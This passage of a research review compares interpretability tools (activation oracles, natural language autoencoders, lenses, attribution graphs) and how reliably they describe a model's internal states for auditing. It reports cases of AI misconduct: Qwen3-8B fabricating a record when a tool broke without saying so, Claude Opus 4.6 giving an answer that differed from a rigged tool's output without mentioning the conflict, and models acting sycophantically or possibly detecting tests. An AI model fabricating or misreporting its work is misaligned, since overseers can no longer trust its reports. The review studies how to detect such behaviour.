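The fantasy version also rules out lucky guesses. The target had learned its facts reasonably well, completing between 50 and 92 percent of them when prompted directly, depending on the attribute. But a score of zero could have more than one explanation. To answer correctly, the verbalizer would have to write "Zephyrball", a word it had never encountered, which is the zugzwang problem again. The target also may not recall a person's favourite sport when it only reads the name.

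Li and colleagues addressed the missing vocabulary by training a verbalizer on biographies from the fantasy world. They used a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and left 40 of them out of the verbalizer's training but not the target's. On those 40, the *LatentQA* verbalizer averaged 24 percent and a linear probe got 25 percent. Guessing would get about 10 percent if the answers were equally common. The probe's result shows that the activations held at least some of the information, though not in a form that was easy to read.

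The researchers also gave this verbalizer activations from an ordinary Llama that had no information about the fantasy world, and it averaged 27 percent. A faithful verbalizer should have got nothing right beyond lucky guesses. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the second test used names that the verbalizer had already learned, so it could answer from memory. The first score may therefore include some information from the target. But an auditor would see the same kind of confident answer in both cases and couldn't tell which one described the target.

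In one other experiment, the verbalizer had modest success recovering information from the target. The target read a list of a person's attributes followed by "Their name is", and the verbalizer had learned different attributes for the same names. Using activations from the last layers, the verbalizer gave part of the right name up to 14 percent of the time, but never the full name. Both models were versions of Llama, so the verbalizer's late layers could simply finish the target's computation, and Li and colleagues point out that the logit lens would do the same job.

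They conclude that verbalizers may need to share the target's knowledge to describe it, which would make them least useful for discovering knowledge that a model has and we lack. The study is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The models all had about 8 billion parameters, the tasks were mostly short factual questions, and the researchers inverted activations from only two layers. More importantly, the verbalizers were Patchscopes and *LatentQA*. Activation oracles train on far more varied data, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't learn from questions about prompts at all.

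### Activation oracles on safety tasks

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the publicly released oracles on questions that a safety researcher might ask. The target was mostly Qwen3-32B, working through problems in a written chain of thought.

About half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be wrong. For example, "The model is uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation" fits almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often invented. While the target was processing a puzzle about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, the oracle generated a description of the target considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

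Oracles are especially prone to text inversion because most of their training is predicting the words near an activation. If the target has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle's output describes the target as unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only be repeating a nearby phrase. Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed three tests in which the nearby text wouldn't help.

In the first, the target had to solve an arithmetic problem without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the upcoming number. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8369.

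The second test was about sycophancy, which here means that the target changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference without mentioning that preference in its reasoning. The researchers scored the oracle by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen sycophantic case above a randomly chosen honest one. The oracle got between 0.55 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe on the same activations got 0.77, which is probably too high because the researchers tested the probe on its own training data.

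The third test used pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a crucial fact. The researchers inserted identical neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", into the target's reasoning on both, and gave the oracle the activations on those phrases. If the target's state reflected the missing fact, the activations should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information 59 percent of the time even when nothing was missing. The test may partly underestimate the oracle, since nobody showed that the activations on such bland phrases contain the information.

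The researchers also studied backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders its reasoning. They found 15 cases where they could edit the earlier reasoning so that the target backtracked for a new reason, while the words given to the oracle stayed the same. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of the 15. In all 8, the reason was a word or phrase that came immediately before the words given to the oracle.

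Another experiment tested the oracle's own knowledge. Qwen models have learned facts about politically sensitive events in China but often withhold or deny them. The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with the target's activations and in 7 of 9 without them. The oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it had already learned these facts, and its training had apparently made it more likely to state them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations.

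The oracle did better in some tests. When the researchers steered the target very weakly towards pirates, the oracle mentioned "the mysteries of the sea" while the target's output still looked normal to a model that read only the text. The oracle also chose the right kind of backtracking from four options 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a model that had only the text. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

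A verbalizer's training can also make it leave things out. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that couldn't name the concept they had been fine-tuned on. A simple linear readout could still find the concept inside the oracle, and disabling some of its middle and late layers restored the correct answer. These oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers, so an oracle's failure to report information is weak evidence that the information is absent, even when the oracle clearly receives its input.

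### Better training and AObench

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They think the *LatentQA* questions encourage vagueness and guessing, because the activations often don't contain the answers. They replaced these questions by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's own chains of thought in two and write new questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained the oracle to predict nearby words in the target's own writing instead of web text, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and injected these activations more strongly.

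To measure the result, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes the three from Jakkli and colleagues. One test gives the oracle activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. On a scale where chance is 0, the original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new recipe 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so vagueness is still a problem. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and say that the new oracles are mainly more pleasant to use.

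They also argue that part of the earlier failure came from how people used the oracles. The original oracle answered "No" to most yes-or-no questions, so it was right 50 percent of the time on their sycophancy test. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the target was sycophantic than when it wasn't, and its AUC was 0.83. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who also reported AUC, unless they calculated it from the oracle's final answers instead of its probabilities.

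The number of activations also matters. When asked why a smaller target, Qwen3-8B, was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. With fifty, it scored higher than an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text.

Repeated sampling helps filter out invented answers. On the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time with one answer per question. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent, but left only about a fifth of the cases. Fewer, more reliable answers are probably more useful to an auditor than a full set in which about half are wrong.

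Bauer and colleagues report in a footnote that a model trained on the same questions, with all the preceding text but no activations, did about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. But the result is plausible, because the oracle is a copy of the target and can compute the same activations itself if it reads the same text. If the result holds, an oracle adds little for monitoring a model whose text we can read. It would still be useful for finding which activation contains a particular piece of information, and for auditing a model whose weights differ from the oracle's.

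### What a fair test requires

PersonaQA is a test of that last kind, because only the target has learned the biographies. The oracle scores given earlier, about 14 percent for the open models and 35 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, come from Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the shuffled dataset. These scores are better than the *LatentQA* verbalizer's on shuffled facts, but it is hard to say how much better, because the two groups used biographies of different people and asked about them differently.

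It is also unclear what a good score would be. The targets answered over 80 percent of open questions about the invented people correctly but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so they may not represent the facts very robustly. Too few of the people shared each answer to train a probe for comparison. For Claude, the amount and variety of oracle training made no clear difference. Some of the 14 percent may be luck, because real foods and sports can be guessed. AObench doesn't resolve this because, according to Bauer and colleagues, its PersonaQA test is about the system prompt.

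A fair test needs a target that contains information absent from both the input and the verbalizer. The simplest way to arrange this is to use two targets, such as two copies of a model fine-tuned on different biographies of an invented Maria Silva, who likes pizza in one set and sushi in the other. Researchers give both copies the input "My name is Maria Silva" and, for each copy, ask a verbalizer trained on neither set what she likes to eat. Text inversion would give the same result for both copies, and so would the verbalizer's existing associations with the name. If the verbalizer gets a point only when it is right about both copies, it can't score by giving the same answer for each. With ten equally likely foods, independent random guesses would earn a point 1 percent of the time.

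The answers should be ordinary words, so that a failure can't be due to vocabulary. The researchers should also use a probe to check that the activations contain the fact, because otherwise a low score could be due to the target rather than the verbalizer. The probe requires a dataset in which many people share each answer.

Some existing results come close to this design. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment in which three models, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word, received an identical prompt. The same verbalizer gave a different reading for each model, which text inversion can't explain. The oracle's success with secret words is good evidence for the same reason. So verbalizers can convey privileged information, at least when fine-tuning has put that information in the target.

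That may be an easy case. Narrow fine-tuning can act much like steering, pushing activations constantly in one direction, and the pirate experiment suggests that oracles are good at detecting such a push. Facts like Maria Silva's favourite food are also not strictly privileged, since anyone could learn them by prompting the target. A secret word that the target won't output is closer to what auditors care about.

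A plan is harder to test, because it depends on weights and text that the verbalizer may share. Researchers would have to change the plan without changing the text. In the couplet, they could suppress "rabbit" at the line break, add "green", and ask the verbalizer what word the next line will end with. They should take the activation from several layers after the change, because otherwise the verbalizer could name the vector they added.

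## Whether rebuilding a state shows that its description is true

Researchers can check a description against a change they made themselves, but most states come from ordinary runs in which nobody has changed anything. For those states, developers of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) rely on reconstruction. The reconstructor receives only the text, so if it can rebuild the activation, the text must contain much of the information in the activation. However, a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it incorrectly.

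In the Robin Hood legends, Little John is a very large man. Someone who knows the stories could draw him accurately from his name alone. The drawing would show that the name was enough to identify him, but it would be no evidence that he was little.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point about NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Suppose the description of a state is that it is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The two quoted words identify the state, and they may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. The part about bad news is a claim about what the state does. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector. Altering the state and observing the model's output could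 distinguish the two claims, because they predict different behaviour.

One objection is that claims about what a state means do affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the word only moved the reconstructor to another region of activation space. The evidence that the state mattered to the answer came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They are right in principle, but in practice the reconstructor starts as a copy of a language model that reads ordinary English, so a false claim will often move the vector the wrong way, and truth and score should be somewhat correlated.

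Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will learn the truth from a description. Suppose we swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description that an NLA writes, and had the reconstructor swap them back before rebuilding the activation. Every rebuilt activation would be the same as before, and so would the fraction of variance explained (FVE). But a person who read the description of the couplet would now believe that the model plans to end the line with "mouse". The same holds for any consistent relabelling. The proof shows that false descriptions can score well, but finding out how often NLA descriptions are actually false requires measurement.

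### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus had read. About 64 percent of claims about themes were right, compared with 28 percent of claims that named a person, place or source and 24 percent of claims about details. The false claims were usually close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

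True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final description had appeared in the earlier ones. Repetition is a useful sign that a claim is true, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer is reading similar, neighbouring activations and could make the same mistake ten times.

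They then deleted claims one at a time and measured the damage to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld read this order as a sign that claims help the reconstruction by being close to the text, and that true claims help most because they tend to be closest. They also note that if training favoured true claims, false ones should become rarer, but in the Claude NLAs the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat from the start of reinforcement learning to the end.

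In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on the smaller open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The share of false or unsupported claims and the number of writing defects both rose as the FVE rose. They also scored four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and between 76 and 93 percent of the claims failed. The standard was strict, since a claim failed even if the text merely didn't support it. The flat rate in the Claude NLAs may reflect more capable models or a different judge. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because Anthropic released NLAs only for open models.

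One example suggests why false claims remain in descriptions. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Together, these still convey that the text is revealing someone's real name and that the surname contains "ell", which could well help a reconstructor.

The verbalizer learned from Claude's warm-start descriptions to fill its paragraphs with names and quotations, but the activation may often not hold any, which would leave the verbalizer with nothing true to write. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tried to recover specific facts from single activations of Qwen2.5-7B with linear probes. After correcting for chance, the probes recovered about 6 percent of them, compared with 18 percent for the general topic.

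Dingeto also tested individual claims more directly, by replacing one claim in a description with a false one and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. Changing the claim made a clear difference for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. That is a lower bound, because in a related control, a topic known to be in the activation was detected only 28 percent of the time. When a different model made the edits, it often rewrote the surrounding words too, which inflated the result about sevenfold.

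### Looking for a private code

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together might develop a code that nobody else can read. If the information were in synonym choice or paragraph order, rewriting the description should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow over training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE substantially, but those changes also remove information.

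Dingeto found much the same with Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect rebuild:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the individual words | 0.32 |
| Mask the words that carry content | 0.04 |

So the reconstruction depends mostly on the meaning of the text. However, a code in which "mouse" stands for "rabbit" would pass all of these tests, because a paraphrase would still mention a mouse and a French translation would mention a *souris*. To detect such a code, researchers need a reconstructor that never learned it.

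Dingeto found such codes in small transformers trained on invented stories, where every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words. It also relied on a false claim about what Mia did next, which the activation could not have contained because that part of the story came later. All five runs of standard training produced codes. When Dingeto substituted an independent reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect.

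These stories have only 8 to 20 possible values for each fact, which may make it unusually easy for a code to develop. Denamganaï swapped reconstructors in two full-sized NLAs. With Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer did just as well with its descriptions as the reconstructor that had. With Gemma-3-12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better on some tests, which suggests some private convention between the two. Codes therefore seem to be a real but so far modest problem in NLAs, and they can't explain most of the false claims.

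### An NLA that starts from nonsense

In July 2026, two researchers tested how much an NLA's truthfulness depends on its warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another whose warm start used deliberately false descriptions by Claude. Claude had to identify the important features of a text and then write something related but false. For a text about *arpilleras*, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

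After the warm start, the nonsense version was far behind, with an FVE of 0.33 compared with 0.61. By the end of reinforcement learning it had almost caught up:

| | Normal start | Nonsense start |
|---|---|---|
| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text. An NLA with 99.3 percent implausible claims rebuilt the activations nearly as well as one that made about ten times as many plausible claims.

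The reconstructor may rely mostly on a few true words. Even in its nonsense descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the nonsense may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to interpret, which would make it a kind of code. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

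Either way, a high FVE does not show that a description is true. The result also gives less reason to hope that training will correct a bad start, since the nonsense version barely improved and the normal one got worse. The implications for the best NLAs are less clear, because the experiment used a small, dated model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and even its normal version was wrong over 90 percent of the time. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims at a lower FVE, 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to truth there too.

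Part of the original argument still holds, because reconstruction does remove padding that is the same for every activation. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. It couldn't help to distinguish activations, and it used up tokens that could. If a claim remains after training and appears for only some activations, it probably carries information about something in the activation, though perhaps not what it states.

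### Identifying an activation and telling truth from falsehood

NLA-style descriptions are very good at identifying activations. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), Chalnev turned 1,000 activations into text and back. In 95.7 percent of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to its original than to any of the other 999. Chalnev says this mostly confirms that the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good", and that the outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

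An auditor needs to know which of several claims is true, so Denamganaï wrote a short true account of each of about 95 real conversations, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as replacing a question about trademarks with one about copyright. Denamganaï then tested how well various monitors could pick out the true account. A monitor scores 100 if it ranks the accounts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than it would with evidence from the wrong conversation.

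Monitors that used the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 58 to 74 when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. When the alternatives were the altered versions, a language model reading the NLA's descriptions scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. The same language model scored 92 to 100 when it read the transcript. Part of the gap may arise because one activation doesn't hold every detail of a conversation, though Denamganaï argues that the activations do carry this kind of detail. The NLA's training also doesn't reward getting such details right, because it never compares a true account with a false one.

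An auditor with the transcript doesn't need help with trademarks, so Denamganaï also tested for a fact about the model's own processing, whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations of both models. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information.

This is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses. In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem.

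Some of the most important claims cannot be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only vary the conditions when they studied whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. The NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, more often when the researchers steered the model towards that idea, and generally less often when they made the prompts more realistic. They conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken suspicion. Šekrst and Geld object that a state which merely registered artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. The experiments are good evidence that the state tracks something about testing, but they give little support for the claim that the model suspects a test.

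Šekrst and Geld propose that developers list claims about what a state does separately from claims that only identify it, and publish the rate of false claims alongside the FVE. They also suggest testing individual claims with the kind of edit that turned the rabbit into a mouse. If editing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If the activation does change, steering can show whether the model behaves as it would if the claim were true.

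### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to produce a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly narrows these to the two horizontal ones. The average is (0, 0) both for all four and for the horizontal pair, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

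Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text:

noisy activation = a × h + b × ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a and b set the balance between them. The reconstructor must predict the noise, so it has to model the whole range of activations that fit the text. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), a and b are equal, and the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5). From the copy alone, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, and the best estimate is about (0.3, 0.3). If the text rules out the vertical directions, the best estimate becomes (0.6, 0), and the squared error falls from 0.58 to 0.15. The verbalizer's reward is the negative sum of the reconstructor's errors in predicting the noise, taken over noise levels from almost pure noise to almost none.

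Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training and then for Flow-NLA:

| Target model | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Classification questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

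This improvement is worthwhile and loses almost no useful information, though predictions of how two of the three models would respond to a request get slightly worse. But it mostly stops false claims from increasing during training, and well over half of the claims still fail. The example with four directions also doesn't explain why the descriptions should become truer, since the new reward is still higher for any text that helps to predict the activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

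### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto first tried to improve the verbalizer. Rewarding it for claims that affected the reconstruction only taught it to package its sentences differently. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions cut the share of false claims from 75 to 69 percent. Dingeto then turned to the target model, with a method called RECAP. During training, small linear readers try to identify chosen facts from the target's activations, and their errors count against the target:

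loss = language-modelling loss + w × readers' loss

The weight w sets how much readability matters. In the invented stories, new NLAs trained on these targets got the chosen facts right almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The target's predictions got worse by a negligible 0.001 nats.

The results were weaker in Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to track whether each had appeared recently. When a new verbalizer reported that one of them had appeared, it was right about 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a normally trained model. A new probe did much better than the verbalizer. To test it, Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The best replacements avoided about 87 percent of the usual drop in the score, so the score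 was nearly useless for detecting them. The probe still ranked true words above false ones 95 percent of the time, while a probe on the normally trained model did no better than chance.

That is strong evidence against using reconstruction as a lie detector, but RECAP has a narrow use. It gave no advantage for words that Dingeto had not chosen in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared after a few hundred steps of further training without the readers. Adding it to a finished model requires training that model again. It also ensures only that a fact is present in the activation, not that the model uses it. An auditor who already has a reliable probe for a fact has little need for a paragraph about it.

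### Better inputs, a truth reward and harder tests

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing change the verbalizer's input and reward. Their NLA for Qwen3-8B reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted mixture of activations from earlier positions. For the last 50 rounds of training, Claude Opus 4.8 also scores each description for accuracy. It checks claims about the text against the text, and claims about what comes next against four sampled continuations. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect the score, because Claude can't check them.

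Applied briefly, the accuracy reward substantially reduced false claims. Its main drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the model. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, the ordinary NLA had invented a Korean club at a particular university, while the supervised one referred to an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". A vague description is harder to prove false but isn't much more informative. Even when applied briefly, the reward encourages truth only in claims that someone could have checked anyway, so this training can't settle the more important question of whether the NLA also becomes more truthful about the model's inner state.

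The new tests come closer to what auditors need. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. So descriptions full of false details can still reveal information that is in the model's activations but not in its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 does far better from the text alone, so the information isn't hidden from every reader.

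In another test, Qwen3-8B made up a record when a tool it needed was broken, without disclosing that it had done so. Descriptions of the made-up passage included phrases such as "mock license records". For transcripts with nothing made up, only about 1 percent of descriptions gave a false alarm. Averaging the activations over the passage before describing them made the fabrication easier to detect, until the average extended beyond the passage. The same averaging made a secret word harder to detect, because information about the word was concentrated at the start of the model's reply.

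The NLA had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Its score on this task stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes the researchers tried helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. However, Denamganaï's probe did find the influence of a hint in activations, though in other models and on a different task, so the descriptions may be leaving out information that the activations contain. Running a similar probe on Qwen3-8B would be a simple way to check.

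They also followed the scores through 500 rounds of training. Every score rose steeply in the first 100. After that, some kept rising, but accuracy on a book's period and scores on a mathematics test declined, even though the reconstruction reward was still improving. They suggest that facts useful to an auditor may contribute little to the reconstruction, so training gradually replaces them with facts that contribute more. Anyone who trains an NLA for audits should therefore use tests with known answers to decide when to stop, because the reconstruction reward can keep rising after the descriptions have become less useful.

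## The formats compared on the same questions

Developers usually test a format on the task they built it for, such as reconstruction for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) or interventions for graphs. An investigator with a question about a model may have several formats to choose from. But few experiments have tried more than one format on the same case, so comparisons often have to rely on results from different models.

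### Why did it give this answer?

One exception is the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 although a rigged tool had returned 492. Automated tests before the model's release had shown that it sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In this case, its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons but required it to report results accurately. The model never mentioned the conflict, so someone who read only the transcript couldn't tell whether it had overlooked the tool's result, distrusted it or deliberately misreported it.

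The NLA's descriptions referred to a cached answer from before the tool call. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered, rather than having planned to mislead the user.

An attribution graph could test the claim about the cached answer. It showed an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call and an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. Both features influenced the model's answer, the first more strongly. So the descriptions were right that a cached answer existed but slightly wrong about its role, because the tool's result also had some influence.

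The graph gave the better-supported answer, though the researchers knew what to look for in it because they had read the text. The graph can't show why the model gave more weight to its own answer, because the method holds attention fixed. It also doesn't address deception, for which the only evidence is where a few phrases appeared in the descriptions.

Sometimes no representation of a run can give the full answer, because the cause lies in training. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. In one prompt, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". In each of five transcripts with switches to different languages, the descriptions mentioned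 the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

This persistence made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. The text suggested this explanation but could not confirm it, so they searched the training data and found such examples.

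### What steps did it take?

In July 2026, researchers tested whether NLAs can reveal reasoning that a model does without writing it down. They used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 900 math competition problems, two thirds of them for American middle-school students. Each model had to answer immediately. The NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer, and a language model graded the description for signs of the answer and the reasoning behind it.

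Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. For these problems, the descriptions contained the following:

| In the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of relevant reasoning | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
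| Reasoning that hangs together | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Coherent reasoning therefore appeared for only about 7 of each model's 45 correct answers. The descriptions were even less useful for explaining mistakes. They contained hints of a possible cause for 6 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and 3 percent of Llama's. The Qwen NLA did much worse than the other two.

The target models may be partly responsible. Models of this size may do little hidden reasoning, and the NLAs read a layer about two thirds of the way through, where the model may not have settled on an answer. But the reconstructions were also too coarse for the task. The researchers varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. Within this set of nearly identical prompts, always guessing the average activation gave a smaller error than any of the three NLAs. Gemma's reconstructions changed with the price,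 so its descriptions conveyed something about it, but Qwen's reconstructions did not seem to change.

Even the descriptions with sensible reasoning are hard to trust. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, a single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten was as good. A verbalizer that recovered the problem from the activation could therefore invent plausible reasoning without lowering its score.

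An intervention was similarly inconclusive. Gemma had wrongly answered one problem by giving the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that passes some tests for primes. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers. When the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference vector, it gave the right answer. But the corresponding vector from another problem also worked 17 percent of the time, and Claude Opus could guess the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

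The researchers also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given activations from the whole problem, it reliably produced a fluent solution with the right answer. It did so just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was apparently solving the problem itself.

Vectors do better on intermediate results, though they give words without the reasoning that connects them. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) had shown "nine" and then "seven" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently worked out 3² − 2. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original averages derivatives over many token positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster and combines the matrices with learned weights. In practice, the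 weights mainly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes no more computation. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate values of a calculation more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

Of the existing formats, only a graph shows how the model got from one intermediate value to the next. For example, a graph showed the two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. For a question about steps, a successful graph gives the best answer, a lens gives useful fragments, and current descriptions of single activations are unreliable.

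#### Describing a stack of layers

An NLA describes one activation, so it is not surprising that it struggles to describe a process. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a natural language transcoder, which describes the change between two activations. (This is Anwen Hao, not the Hao who introduced Coconut.) If a stack of layers receives h(N) and outputs h(M), the verbalizer gets

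Δ = h(M) − h(N)

and a reconstructor has to rebuild Δ from the description. If the state is (1, 1) before the stack and (3, 2) after it, the description has to convey (2, 1).

The first experiment used all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, as the stack. For the warm start, a teacher model received the text and the tokens whose scores had risen or fallen most between the first state and the last. The teacher wrote two or three points about what Qwen had strengthened, suppressed or resolved, and the verbalizer then learned to write such points from Δ alone. Reinforcement learning raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.119 to 0.503.

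Hao checked 100 descriptions for whether the predicted continuation suited the text and whether the claims about rising and falling tokens were correct:

| | Token claims correct | Token claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation plausible | 20 | 28 |
| Continuation implausible | 28 | 24 |

The descriptions were right about the text 48 times out of 100, and right about what the layers did equally often. They were right about both 20 times, close to the roughly 23 expected if the two were unrelated. So a description that fits the text is no more likely to be right about what the layers did. The method worked best when few continuations were possible, as with "of" after "ranks". It often missed exact dates, names and parts of words, and it sometimes described a token as promoted when its score had fallen.

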